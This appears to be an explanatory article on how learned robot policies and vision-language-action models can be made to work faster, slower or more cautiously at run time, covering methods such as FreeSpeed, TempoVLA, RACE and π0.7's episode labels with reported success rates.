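# Adjusting a learned robot's speed and caution while it works

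## What does it mean to adjust a learned robot's speed or caution?

A program called a policy controls a learned robot by turning what the robot senses into its next movements. Engineers train the policy instead of writing out each motion. Most policies work at a single pace. Researchers have recently built policies, and additions to existing policies, that let a person ask for faster, slower or more careful work at run time (while the policy is operating the robot). The person might move a slider, press a key or add a word to the instruction.

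Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, describe a robot arm pouring grains from a cup. The arm begins so gently that some grains stick to the cup. When a user raises a single number with a keyboard or slider, the arm moves more vigorously and the pour succeeds. In another trial, the arm pulls a drawer so hard that its joints reach their speed limit and the motion becomes unstable. For this task, the user lowers the number for the start of the pull and raises it afterwards.

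In both trials, the user changed the arm's movements by changing one input to the policy. The learned weights, which are the numbers inside the policy set by training, stayed the same, as did the task and the program that drives the motors. The input is a time ratio that sets how fast the policy's internal clock runs, where 1 is the fastest pace learned.

### From camera image to motor command

Many policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, and the recording, called a demonstration, pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with the movements the person made next. Training then searches for the weights that minimize the average difference between the policy's predicted movements and the person's. This procedure doesn't specify a speed, so the policy picks up the demonstrators' pace along with everything else they did, as *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues,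 2026) points out.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. The policy moves the robot, the designers' scoring rule assigns a reward to the outcome, and training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Jia and Chen trained one policy for each task this way, then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

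A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers start from a network that already relates pictures to text and continue its training on robot recordings. The company Physical Intelligence has built one with about five billion weights, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give enough detail to follow one control cycle from start to finish:

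1. Up to four cameras supply images: one at the front, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one at the rear. The network also receives some earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt.
2. From these the network computes an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that it predicts all at once. A chunk has 50 steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second. On a heavier pair of arms that runs at 20 steps a second, it covers two and a half.
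3. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps. By then the network has computed a new chunk from fresh images, and the rest of the old one goes unused. At 50 steps a second the policy therefore looks again every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
4. A low-level controller, a fast conventional program, drives the motors to follow each step. It pushes a joint harder the further the joint is from its target, and damps the motion.

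The robot keeps moving while it computes a chunk, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

Jia and Chen use a tighter loop. Their policy outputs one movement at a time, 20 times a second, to a controller that runs 1,000 times a second, so the motors receive about fifty corrections for each policy output. A camera tracks printed markers on the objects, and the policy receives the objects' positions rather than raw images.

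### Where a setting can act

One way to adjust a robot's speed is to edit the policy's predicted movements before they reach the low-level controller. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this to each chunk of movements and leaves the policy unchanged. If the user asks for double speed, the program skips about half of the steps and lengthens the rest. For half speed, it splits each step into shorter ones. A new request takes effect when the next chunk arrives. The program also holds back where the predicted movements change direction sharply, because such turns tend to mark grasping and placing in the tasks studied.

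Because of that restraint, the realised speed (how fast the task was done) differs from the commanded speed (what the user asked for). On ten simulated tasks, a command of 2× produced a realised speed of about 1.35×. The average success rate was 89%, the same as at normal pace.

A setting can also be part of the policy's input. Jing and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations re-timed to several speeds, then put a phrase such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed" in front of the instruction. The policy then predicts larger or smaller movements per step, and the low-level controller stays the same. In π0.7, the prompt includes labels for the episode's length in steps, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. During training, these labels describe how each recorded episode went. At run time, Ai and colleagues use them to request top quality, no mistakes, and a length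 chosen so that only about 15% of that task's recorded episodes were shorter. They choose the length once per task, so nobody changed the speed mid-task in their experiments, though the prompt can change while the robot works.

The time ratio is another adjustment of this kind. The policy takes the time remaining as an input, and each step reduces it by the real time elapsed multiplied by the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, the time remaining falls by five seconds for every ten real seconds.

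Some designs use both places. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lets the user include a tempo word in the instruction. An added module detects the word from the internal signals of an unchanged VLA and scales the movements the VLA outputs.

A third kind of setting controls how much risk the policy has learned to accept. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their method estimates the whole spread of outcomes from each situation, rather than only the average as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A risk parameter sets how heavily the bad end of that spread counts. They trained one policy across a range of values for this parameter, and the operator sets the value at run time, along with the desired walking speed. The parameter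 is one more number fed into the network, but training tied it to a weighting of good and bad outcomes, whereas a speed phrase is tied to a size of movement.

A scheduler, which is a program or second model, can choose the setting instead of a person. Jing and colleagues pair their policy with a model that uses the current scene to pick a speed for the next few chunks. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained walking policies at several levels of caution and used an algorithm to test them on unfamiliar ground. The algorithm settled on the best performer within two minutes.

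### A replayed path and a reacting policy

Factory robots have had speed controls for decades, but the new settings for learned robots are different. A conventional speed control is predictable because it changes only the timing of a motion. The textbook account in *Trajectory Generation* (Lynch and Park, 2017) splits a robot's motion into a path and a time scaling. The path θ(s) gives the positions the robot passes through as s goes from 0 to 1, and the time scaling s(t) sets when the robot reaches each of them. A speed override changes s(t) but not θ(s). If s advances half as fast, the robot follows the same curve at half the speed at every point.

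The speed slider on an arm from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots takes a value between 0 and 1. Universal Robots' *Setting the speed slider inside program* gives an example in which the value switches between 0.2 and 1.0 while the arm moves through three waypoints, which stay the same at either value. The robot maker ABB advertises this property. According to ABB's *The "Fanta Can" Challenge*, a 1994 demonstration ran a welding torch between wine glasses on exactly the same path as the speed changed, and a 2009 version left one millimetre between moving pins and drink cans. According to ABB's *RobotWare* data sheet, the robot will follow the programmed path whatever its speed. An operator can therefore check a path at low speed and expect the robot to follow the same path at high speed.

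A policy produces each stretch of movement from what the robot currently senses, not from such a curve. What the robot senses depends on where the previous stretch left it. If a user doubles the speed, then by the next observation the arm has travelled further, the cup has swung more and the cameras deliver a different picture. This changes the next stretch of movement, which in turn changes later observations. Hu and colleagues describe how speeding up makes the observations sparser along the route, while slowing down makes them denser. Either change can push the policy out of distribution, into situations unlike those in its training data, where its output is poorly supported.

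Slowing a policy down can also make it fail more often. Slowing policies to a commanded 0.3× speed just by shortening every step reduced average success across ten simulated tasks from 89% to 74%. Success improved on two tasks but fell from 96% to 46% on another.

Reaction is only part of the explanation. Jing and colleagues also replayed re-timed demonstrations in a simulator with no policy running. The replays succeeded 97.6% of the time at the original speed, 83.0% at half speed and 67.5% at double speed, even though the commanded displacement was practically identical. Since nothing was reacting to the camera, the losses presumably came from how the simulated arm tracked the altered steps and how the objects responded to being touched. ABB's promise covers the tool's route, which doesn't guarantee that a grasp will hold at a different speed, and grasping is much of what learned robots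 do.

A policy's success at one setting is therefore weak evidence about its success at another. A user can instead rely on the tested range, which is the set of settings, tasks and conditions under which somebody has measured the policy's success.

### Why slow and careful are different requests

Slowing a robot down does not necessarily make it more careful, though people tend to treat the two requests as the same. Jia and Chen split each of an ordinary policy's movements into three, so that the arm did the same things at a lower speed. The arm still knocked cubes out of place when stacking them, spilled grains when pouring and slipped when opening the drawer, and its success rate hardly changed. These problems came from how the arm made contact, which the lower speed did not change. In the pouring trial at the start of this section, the arm failed in the opposite way: it was so gentle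 that the cup did not empty.

Training data can make the two requests even harder to separate. Ai and colleagues note that the faster episodes in their recordings are often better, with fewer mistakes. An episode may be long because the robot fumbled, so a policy trained on such data could plausibly hesitate when asked to go slowly. Separate labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the user ask for good work without asking for slow work.

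An experiment with the four-legged robot ANYmal separates speed from caution most clearly. Schneider and colleagues commanded the robot to walk up a 41 cm step at 1.2 metres per second and changed only the risk parameter. At the risk-averse setting, the robot did not attempt the step in six of seven tries, and often just stood in front of it. At the neutral and risk-seeking settings, it attempted the step every time and failed every time. Caution avoided most of the failed attempts, but it also meant that the robot usually did not do what its operator had told it to do.

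The speed and caution settings still overlap in their effects. On a simulated obstacle course, the risk-seeking setting generally made the robot walk faster as well. Here, a caution setting means one that changes how much risk the policy accepts, which may or may not change the robot's speed.

### Stopping, taking over and giving a new task

Neither the speed setting nor the caution setting is a way to stop the robot. Jia and Chen trained their policy on time ratios from 0.2 to 1, so the lowest ratio makes the robot work slowly, and zero is outside the range. When ANYmal stands in front of the step, it still has power and its policy is still running.

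Stopping a robot is a separate function from adjusting its speed. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual*, which covers a conventional arm, lists three stop categories from an international standard. In category 0, the system cuts power immediately. In category 1, it brings the arm to a controlled halt and then cuts power. In category 2, it halts the arm along its trajectory and keeps the drives powered. The manual covers the speed slider elsewhere, as part of the screen for running programs.

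Taking over the robot also differs from adjusting its speed or caution, because the person then supplies the movement. On the same arm, a user can lightly press and hold a button and pull the arm into position by hand, a mode that Universal Robots calls freedrive. When someone changes a speed or caution setting, the policy still produces all of the movement.

Adjusting a robot's speed or caution changes how it does a task without changing the task itself. By contrast, Ai and colleagues gave their robot a new task when they coached it aloud, one step at a time, through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not been trained to do. In a system like theirs, a single prompt can combine both kinds of request by naming the task (peel vegetables), the current step (pick up the peeler), the speed and the quality. The word "stop" in that prompt would be another instruction for the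 network to interpret, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power whatever the network outputs.

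## Can a finished policy be sped up or slowed down without retraining?

A finished policy can run faster or slower without retraining, because a program can edit each action chunk after the policy predicts it and before the motors receive it. When a user set FreeSpeed, the chunk-editing method from the previous section, to four times the normal speed, a real arm finished its tasks only about 1.75 times as fast as usual.

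### Resampling an action chunk

The basic edit, resampling, changes the number of steps in a chunk while the robot keeps carrying out steps at its usual rate. *Speedup Patch* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that the details depend on what the policy outputs. If it outputs positions for the arm to reach, a program doubles the speed by keeping every second position. If it outputs increments, such as 10 mm to the left of the current position, skipping one would lose the distance it covers, so the program adds each pair of neighbouring increments together. In both cases 12 steps become 6, and the arm covers the same ground in half the time. For half speed, the program splits each movement in two, turning 12 steps into 24.

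The drop in success from speeding up a policy varies from one policy to another. Wu and colleagues halved the number of steps for two kinds of policy on 20 simulated household tasks. Average success fell from 66% to 61% for one and from 51% to 40% for the other.

Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, tried skipping steps on a real arm that placed a cup on a plate and pushed another cup up to a bowl. The runs got shorter at two and four times the normal speed, but the arm failed more often as the speed rose. The push failed when the skipped steps included lining up the gripper behind the cup.

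### Where the losses come from

According to Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, missed steps are a smaller problem than the wider spacing of the observations, which pushes the policy further out of distribution as the speed rises.

The shape of the movement matters too. On a straight stretch, one long step follows the same path as several short ones and ends in the same place. Around a turn, a long step cuts the corner, so the next image may show the arm somewhere it never went in the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues found that resampled and original chunks led to similar observations along straight segments but quite different ones around turns and during jittery motion.

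Grasping and releasing leave the least room for such errors. In Hu and colleagues' filmed runs of a cube-stacking task, every failure happened at the grasp or the release. At a 4× command, the gripper closed without lifting the cube. At 2× and at 0.2×, the arm lifted the cube but let go of it beside the other cube.

*Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) offers a more mechanical explanation. The low-level controller of the simulated arm moves the hand by at most 5 cm along each axis per step and cuts off anything beyond that. Li, Liu and Zhao multiplied a finished policy's movements by 1.25 in a task where the arm picks up a can. The limit shortened the movement in about three quarters of the steps in which the arm was travelling and four fifths of those in which it was carrying the can, but only 3% of those in its slow approach.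 The multiplier therefore mainly sped up the approach to the can, where extra speed did the most harm. At a multiplier of 2, successful runs were only 13% shorter and the success rate dropped by 26 percentage points.

This explanation can't account for all the losses. Hu and colleagues raised the equivalent limit fourfold in their own simulations, so the controller cut nothing off. Plain resampling at 2× still reduced average success on ten tasks from 89% to 61%. Slowing down also causes failures, even though shorter movements are well within any such limit. Both problems probably occur together on a robot with a fixed limit.

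Li and colleagues also changed the speed for a short random stretch of each run and recorded how far the arm strayed from its usual path. Success stayed near normal until the arm had strayed by 40 to 90 mm, depending on the task and policy. Beyond that point, the success rate dropped to between 15% and 40% and fell no further as the arm strayed more. A user who raises the speed gradually may therefore see no warning before the policy starts to fail.

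### How FreeSpeed scales each movement

FreeSpeed resamples the chunk and then multiplies the length of the remaining movements by a factor f. This factor is what makes the program hold back at turns. Hu and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. For each pair of neighbouring movements, the program computes the cosine inconsistency d = 1 − cos(angle between them). This is 0 if both movements point the same way, 1 at a right angle and 2 for a full reversal.
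2. It takes the largest d in the chunk and calls it I. One sharp turn therefore sets the value for the whole chunk.
3. It computes f = fc + (fs − fc) · exp(−λI), and multiplies every remaining movement and rotation of the hand by f. The gripper's open and close commands stay as they are.

Here fs is the factor for a perfectly straight chunk, fc is the factor that f approaches as the turns get sharper, and λ sets how quickly f moves from fs to fc. Hu and colleagues use λ = 50 throughout. For speeding up, fs is 0.9 times the command and fc is 1. For slowing down, fs equals the command and fc lies between the command and 1. They use the same values for every task and policy.

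To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a chunk has four movements of 10 mm each and the user asks for 2×. Resampling leaves two movements, with fs = 1.8 and fc = 1.

- If the chunk is straight, I = 0 and f = 1.8. The arm makes two movements of 18 mm, so it travels at 1.8 times its normal pace.
- If one pair of movements bends by 10 degrees, I ≈ 0.015 and exp(−50 × 0.015) ≈ 0.47, so f ≈ 1 + 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ 1.4. The movements are about 14 mm long.
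- If the bend is 30 degrees, I ≈ 0.13 and the exponential term almost vanishes, so f ≈ 1. The arm makes two movements of the normal 10 mm.

A 30-degree bend is thus enough to cancel nearly all of the lengthening. In that case the arm also covers only half the predicted distance before the policy gets a new observation, which gives the policy more chances to correct itself.

The rule depends on the link between turns and delicate moments, which Hu and colleagues found in roughly 50 demonstrations of each of five simulated tasks. They attribute the link partly to the demonstrators, who slow down and hesitate at such moments, leaving small turns and jitter in the recordings. The policy then reproduces the jitter. Turns are therefore an indirect sign of delicacy, and some delicate movements won't contain them. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues give the example of an arm that carries a full cup of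 water to a pot and spills it when the whole movement is sped up. If the arm carried that cup in a straight line, FreeSpeed would compute a value of I close to zero and lengthen the movements by the largest amount.

### Commanded and realised speed on a real arm

Hu and colleagues tested FreeSpeed on one arm of a Rokae humanoid robot. The arm put a peach on a plate, dropped a tennis ball into a can, stacked one cube on another and poured almonds from one cup into another. Each task had its own policy, trained on 50 demonstrations. They ran each task 20 times at each of seven commanded speeds and compared FreeSpeed with plain resampling.

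| Commanded speed | Success, plain resampling | Success, FreeSpeed | Realised speed, FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 90.0% | 0.40× |
| 0.3× | 66.2% | 93.8% | 0.47× |
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 1× (unmodified policy) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 1.00× |
| 2× | 77.5% | 97.5% | 1.44× |
| 3× | 38.8% | 95.0% | 1.62× |
| 4× | 11.2% | 91.2% | 1.75× |

At 4×, plain resampling succeeded in 9 of 80 runs and FreeSpeed in 73, a difference far too large to be chance. The small differences between FreeSpeed's results at different speeds are much weaker evidence. Its best result, at 2×, was only three more successes in 80 runs than the unmodified policy achieved, which doesn't show that speeding up improves the policy.

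The last column shows how far the actual speed is from the commanded speed. Doubling the command from 2× to 4× makes the task finish about a fifth faster. The robot also slows down less than commanded, running at two fifths speed when set to one fifth. The actual speed at a given command also depends on the task. At 4×, it ranged from 1.60× for the peach to 1.97× for the cubes.

These realised speeds are averages over whole tasks. The arm's peak speed can be much higher, and it matters more to a person standing nearby. At a 4× command, the rule multiplies the movements in a perfectly straight chunk by 3.6, so the arm can cross open space at several times its usual pace even though the whole task takes more than half the usual time.

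At 4×, plain resampling reached a realised speed of 2.18× on the almond task. The arm never succeeded at the other three tasks, and Hu and colleagues calculate speed only from successful runs, so plain resampling's apparent speed advantage is based on the almond task alone.

### Distance from the training data

Hu and colleagues also checked whether FreeSpeed keeps the policy's observations closer to its training data, using a simulated task in which the arm puts a bowl in a tray. Before predicting a chunk, the policy condenses its recent observations into a list of 3,072 numbers. The researchers measured the average distance from each list to the five most similar of 6,176 lists from the demonstrations.

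At a 2× command, the median distance under plain resampling was 1.79 times that of the unmodified policy, compared with 1.09 times under FreeSpeed. At 0.3×, the figures were 1.68 and 1.13. On this task at 2×, the arm succeeded in 42% of runs with plain resampling and in all runs with FreeSpeed.

Each list covers eight successive frames, so wider spacing between frames could have raised the distance even if the arm had stayed in familiar places. To check this, Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with only the latest frame. At 2×, the ratios were 1.82 for plain resampling and 1.05 for FreeSpeed, which suggests that plain resampling took the arm into less familiar situations. This is good evidence for the observation-based explanation, though it comes from a single simulated task.

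The tests so far held one command for the whole run, but a person with a slider may change it often. Hu and colleagues simulated an extreme case, picking a new random command for every chunk. On ten tasks, with commands between 0.3× and 2×, their single-task policies succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 88% at normal speed. On 40 tasks, with commands between 0.2× and 4×, π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 97% of runs both with and without the changes. Frequent speed changes don't seem to lower the success rate in simulation, but the real arm ran only at fixed commands.

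### What limits the method

FreeSpeed can speed up a task only as far as the task contains free motion, stretches where the arm moves in a steady direction. On one simulated task it reached a realised speed of 2.53× with no loss of success. Tasks that consist mostly of approaching, grasping and fitting can be sped up only a little, and commanding a higher speed can still make them fail more often. On three tasks from Robomimic, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks that includes fitting a nut onto a peg, the unmodified policies succeeded in 74% of runs. At a 4× command, FreeSpeed lost about a quarter of those successes, falling to 55%, for a realised speed of only 1.47×. Plain resampling did worse, succeeding in 25% of runs.

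The method also has no touch or force data. It sets the speed entirely from the movements that the policy predicts, so a slipping object affects the speed only if the policy responds by changing direction.

Much of FreeSpeed's advantage over plain resampling comes from commanding a lower speed. In a test on three simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues kept the 2× resampling but used one constant factor. With a factor of 1.4, the arm succeeded in 92% of runs at a realised speed of 1.37×. FreeSpeed did only slightly better, with 95% at 1.38×. The best constant factor varied by task, from 1.3 to 1.8 on a score that combined speed and success. The adaptive rule is therefore useful for a policy that performs many tasks, because the user does not have to search for a factor for each one.

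Retraining the policy doesn't clearly produce a larger speedup. By Hu and colleagues' calculation, Jing and colleagues' speed-conditioned policy achieved a speedup of about 1.36× on the same 40-task benchmark, and FreeSpeed achieved 1.34×, both with almost no loss of success. The retrained policy needed a command of only 1.5×, compared with 2× for FreeSpeed, so its commanded speedup was closer to its actual one.

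### Retiming a chunk to the robot's physical limits

RACE, a method from Kim, Kim and Lim's *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed* (2026), bases the arm's speed on how fast the motors can drive it rather than how fast the user wants it to go. It treats each chunk somewhat like a factory robot's path. It fits a smooth curve q(s) through the predicted joint positions, then looks for the time scaling s(t) that gets the arm to the end soonest without exceeding the limits on joint speed and motor torque.

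Bends in the curve limit the arm's speed because of the second term in the joints' acceleration, q̈ = q′(s)·s̈ + q″(s)·ṡ², where a prime is a derivative along the curve and a dot is a derivative in time. That term depends on how sharply the curve bends and grows with the square of the speed, so taking a bend twice as fast requires four times as much of this acceleration. The program works backwards from the end of the chunk to find which speeds are feasible at each point, then forwards, choosing the highest feasible speed at each one. If no feasible timing exists, the arm runs at its original rate until the program finds one.

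Kim and colleagues give the example of an arm that lifts an object straight up and then moves it sideways. At four times the speed, turning the corner would require more torque than the motors can produce and could trigger a protective stop. RACE slows down for the corner and speeds up before and after it. FreeSpeed would also slow down there, but for a different reason, which is that a turn suggests the arm is doing something delicate.

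RACE changes the policy and the low-level controller, both of which FreeSpeed leaves alone. When a person steers a robot, the arm usually lags behind the commands, and a policy that imitates the commands depends on that lag. At a higher speed each command has less time to act, so the arm ends up somewhere else. Kim and colleagues therefore train or fine-tune the policy to predict the positions that the arm actually reached. They also make the controller stiffer, so that it pushes harder towards each target and the arm gets there in less time, and they speed up the gripper. RACE only partly helps someone with a finished policy, since the retiming needs no training but the rest of the method does.

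A third part of RACE deals with computing delay. The arm keeps moving while a new chunk is computed, so switching to that chunk may cause a jerk. The program gets several candidate chunks from the policy and picks the one that continues most smoothly from the arm's current motion.

These changes bring the arm much closer to its physical limits. On four simulated Robomimic tasks, RACE ran at 1.8 to 2.1 times the speed of the demonstrations. On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, it succeeded in 71.5% of runs, about the same as the unmodified policy's 69%. Kim and colleagues report that a real arm fitting a door into a cabinet ran at up to four times the original policy's speed without a loss of success. Part of that gain comes from removing the original policy's pauses after every 16 steps to compute the next chunk.

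RACE offers no speed setting for the user, and neither do SAIL and *SpeedTuning* (2026), two methods that learn when to speed up. A designer could slow the arm down by lowering the limits, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this as a way to control speed.

The motors' limits are also a poor guide to how fast a hand can safely touch things. *RoboPace* (Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on placing a cup, putting socks in a container and building a pyramid of cups. With RACE's retiming and its choice between candidate chunks, the robot succeeded in 1 of 50 trials, though this isn't a fair test of RACE as a whole because it left out the retraining. RoboPace's own method also leaves the policy unchanged, but adds a second, small model that predicts contact from the wrist cameras. The method usually limits the hands to 2 cm per second near a predicted contact, and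 with it the robot succeeded in 32 of 50 trials. Slowing everything to a third of the demonstration speed produced 22 successes and took about twice as long on four of the five subtasks.

Success depended on the contact limit. Shirasaka and colleagues varied this limit in one phase of the pyramid task, running five trials with each of six methods of joining successive chunks. At 1 cm per second, each method succeeded in three to five trials, but at 4 cm per second, none succeeded in more than two.

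## How is a policy built to follow a speed request?

A policy can learn to follow a speed request if it trains on examples of the same tasks at different speeds, each labeled with its speed. It then predicts different movements for different requests, so no program has to edit them afterwards. Recording every task at several speeds would take a lot of work, so developers either re-time existing recordings or label recordings that already differ in speed.

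Re-timing alone doesn't give the user a speed setting. *RePace* (2026) compares six methods of speeding up robot policies, and of these only TempoVLA lets a user choose the speed while the robot works. VOLT also lets a user choose a speed factor, but only before training.

### Re-timing the demonstrations

Jing and colleagues published TempoVLA in June 2026. During training, their program re-times each demonstration to a target speed in three steps:

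1. It cuts the demonstration into segments of consistent motion. Each recorded step counts as still, moving, rotating, or both moving and rotating, and a new segment starts wherever this changes. The program also cuts where the direction turns sharply (by more than 90 degrees in simulation, or 60 on a real arm) and wherever the gripper opens or closes.
2. It writes the target speed as a fraction in lowest terms, s = q/p. Within each segment, it replaces every group of q movements with p equal movements that cover the same total distance.
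3. It varies where the groups begin, by leaving a random number of movements, from 0 to q − 1, unchanged at the start of each segment.

Suppose the target speed is 1.5× (s = 3/2) and the arm makes three movements of 2, 4 and 3 mm in one direction. The program replaces them with two movements of 4.5 mm, which cover the same 9 mm. The robot makes movements at a fixed rate, so it covers that distance in two thirds of the time. For half speed (s = 1/2), the program splits each movement into two equal ones.

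The cuts prevent merges that would destroy the motion. If the arm moved 4 mm forward and then 4 mm back, merging the two movements would sum them to zero, and both would vanish. Merging actions from before and after the gripper closes would blend the approach to an object with the lift that follows.

Movements left over at the end of a segment, too few to fill a group, stay as they are, so the re-timed demonstrations are slightly slower than the target. Each simulated demonstration had about six segments, averaging 41 steps per segment. At 3/2, a 41-step segment contains 13 full groups, which become 26 steps, plus two leftover steps, for a total of 28 steps, or 1.46 times the original speed. Over all the simulated demonstrations, the program achieved 1.43 times the original speed.

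The program picks a new random starting point for the groups each time it uses a demonstration, so every image eventually comes at the start of a group. This matters because once three movements have become two, only the group's first image still matches a movement that begins there. If the groups were fixed, the policy would never learn from the other two images at that speed.

The method requires movements to be written so that adding two of them gives the same result as making one after the other. Joint velocities and changes in the hand's position can be added this way, but some common formats for rotations cannot, so a program would have to convert them first.

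### Feeding the speed into the network

Re-timing produces many examples in which the same image goes with larger or smaller movements. The policy needs the speed as an input to tell them apart, and Jing and colleagues compared three ways of supplying it:

- **A text phrase.** The program puts the speed in front of the instruction in words, and the network's design stays the same.
- **A learned modulation.** A small additional network converts the speed into a list of values. These values rescale the signals in every layer of the part of the policy that produces movements.
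- **Prompt tokens.** The network processes its input as tokens, which usually stand for pieces of text or image. For each training speed, the developers add eight tokens whose content comes from training instead of from any text.

Jing and colleagues trained each version at 0.75×, 1×, 1.25× and 1.5×, starting from π0.5, and tested it at the same speeds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated arm tasks. The average success rates were 96.8% for the text phrase, 96.8% for the modulation and 96.5% for the tokens. The three versions also took about the same number of steps. They conclude that speed control is easy to add once the re-timed data exists, whichever input method a developer picks. They use the text phrase because it is the simplest.

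The methods differ for speeds that were not in the training data. With prompt tokens, the program picks the nearest training speed, so a request for 1.1× has the same effect as a request for 1×. A text phrase can contain any number, but Jing and colleagues tested their policies only at the training speeds, so a slider that moves smoothly between those speeds would go beyond what they tested.

### Success and realised speed at moderate settings

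Within this moderate range, the speed request hardly affected success in simulation. The table shows the results for the text phrase and the speeds that a real Franka arm reached.

| Commanded speed | Success, simulation | Realised speed, simulation | Realised speed, Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75× | 96.5% | 0.77× | 0.63× |
| 1× | 96.9% | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 1.25× | 97.0% | 1.19× | 1.29× |
| 1.5× | 96.8% | 1.36× | 1.48× |

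In simulation, the policy didn't reach the higher commanded speeds, partly because the re-timed demonstrations didn't either. Jing and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to extra steps after failed first attempts and to the low-level controller, which can't fully follow large movements.

The policy succeeded more often than replays of the re-timed demonstrations it learned from. At 1.5×, it succeeded in 96.8% of runs, compared with 81.6% for the replays without a policy described earlier. This is presumably because the policy can correct small errors as it sees new images, which a replay cannot do.

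Tests on the Franka arm covered four pick-and-place tasks and one task with a deformable object, using 50 demonstrations of each. The arm performed every task 10 times at each speed, for a total of 50 runs per speed. Its actual speed was close to the requested speed for the two faster commands, but it slowed down more than requested for the slow one. At 0.75×, a task should take a third longer than normal, but it took nearly 60% longer.

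Jing and colleagues' results support the claim that training at several speeds does little harm to the policy at normal speed, but not their stronger claim that it improves the policy there. On the Franka arm, the success rate at 1× was 88%, compared with 80% for a policy trained at only one speed. That is 44 successes instead of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. In simulation, the average success rate rose only from 96.7% to 96.9%. Success increased by one or two percentage points on the tasks that test different objects and goals, but fell from 95.8% to 92.8% on the longest tasks.

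Training on a wider set of speeds, from 0.5× to 2×, raised the success rate at 1.25× and 1.5× by about half a percentage point. But a policy trained at speeds up to 4× failed in most runs at 4×.

### Does training work better than skipping steps?

In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to speed up a policy on a real robot with multi-fingered hands. They trained one policy at 1×, 2× and 3× speed by taking every, every second or every third movement from the recordings, and fed in the speed as a learned modulation. The second policy had the same design, recordings and amount of training but learned only the normal speed, so they sped it up by skipping movements at run time.

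At normal speed, both policies succeeded in all 20 trials of a table-tidying task, which took about 82 seconds. At a 3× command, the policy trained at several speeds succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and took 40.4 seconds on average, while the other succeeded in 10 of 20 and took 39.5 seconds. Both worked at about twice the normal speed, but the first was much more reliable. At a 2× command, they succeeded in 18 and 16 trials respectively, a difference too small to show which policy is more reliable.

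This is good evidence that training at several speeds works better than plain skipping, at least for one task. It doesn't show that training works better than every run-time edit, because Ma and colleagues didn't test a method like Hu and colleagues' FreeSpeed, which also greatly outperformed plain skipping.

### Labels for length, quality and mistakes

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, learns about speed without re-timing. Its training data includes skilled demonstrations, clumsy ones, failures and runs by earlier policies. A policy that simply imitated all of these would blend good and bad ways of doing a task. Ai and colleagues therefore describe each recording in the prompt, so the network can connect each way of working with its description.

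The length label is the number of steps in the whole episode, rounded to the nearest 500, so an episode of 1,900 steps gets the label 2000. People score the quality of each episode and mark the stretches in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. In an example prompt for peeling vegetables, the labels are "Speed: 8000", "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false". On a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps is two minutes and 40 seconds.

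During training, the program leaves out all the labels in 15% of examples, and sometimes leaves out a single label. The policy can then run with any combination of labels, or with none. This also allows a technique called classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the labels' effect. While producing a chunk of movements, the network makes one prediction with the labels and another without them. The program takes the difference between the two and pushes the result further in that direction, by 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2 times the difference. Ai and colleagues use this for tasks that need dexterity, and note that it could guide the robot towards higher speeds.

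At run time, the labels describe the episode the user wants. Ai and colleagues take the episode length from the faster end of the task's recordings, so the requested speed is no higher than the fastest recorded episode reached.

A version of the model trained without the labels did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and the gap was largest in successes per hour. Another test compared eight models trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry recordings, with and without labels. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving performance when the models were trained with labels, but could make it worse when they were not.

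These experiments show that the labels help a policy learn from mixed data. They are weaker evidence that the length label works as a speed setting. Ai and colleagues removed all the labels at once, so the gain in successes per hour could come from the request for speed, the request for quality or both. The comparison also doesn't measure how closely the robot keeps to a requested length. For requests given as a number, Jing and colleagues' measurements of the robot's actual speed do show how closely it complies.

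*Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a policy that uses similar labels. Its prompt can include the episode's length, the smoothness of the movements and whether the robot succeeded. At run time, the length defaults to 200 steps, whereas Ai and colleagues choose a length for each task.

Adding labels to a policy's instructions can also make it fail more often. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports a test of instructions with and without tags for the camera view and starting state. A policy called FastWAM succeeded in 102 of 210 runs with the tags and 147 without them. π0.5 succeeded in 186 runs either way. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy will ignore text it can't use.

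### Taking the tempo from a word

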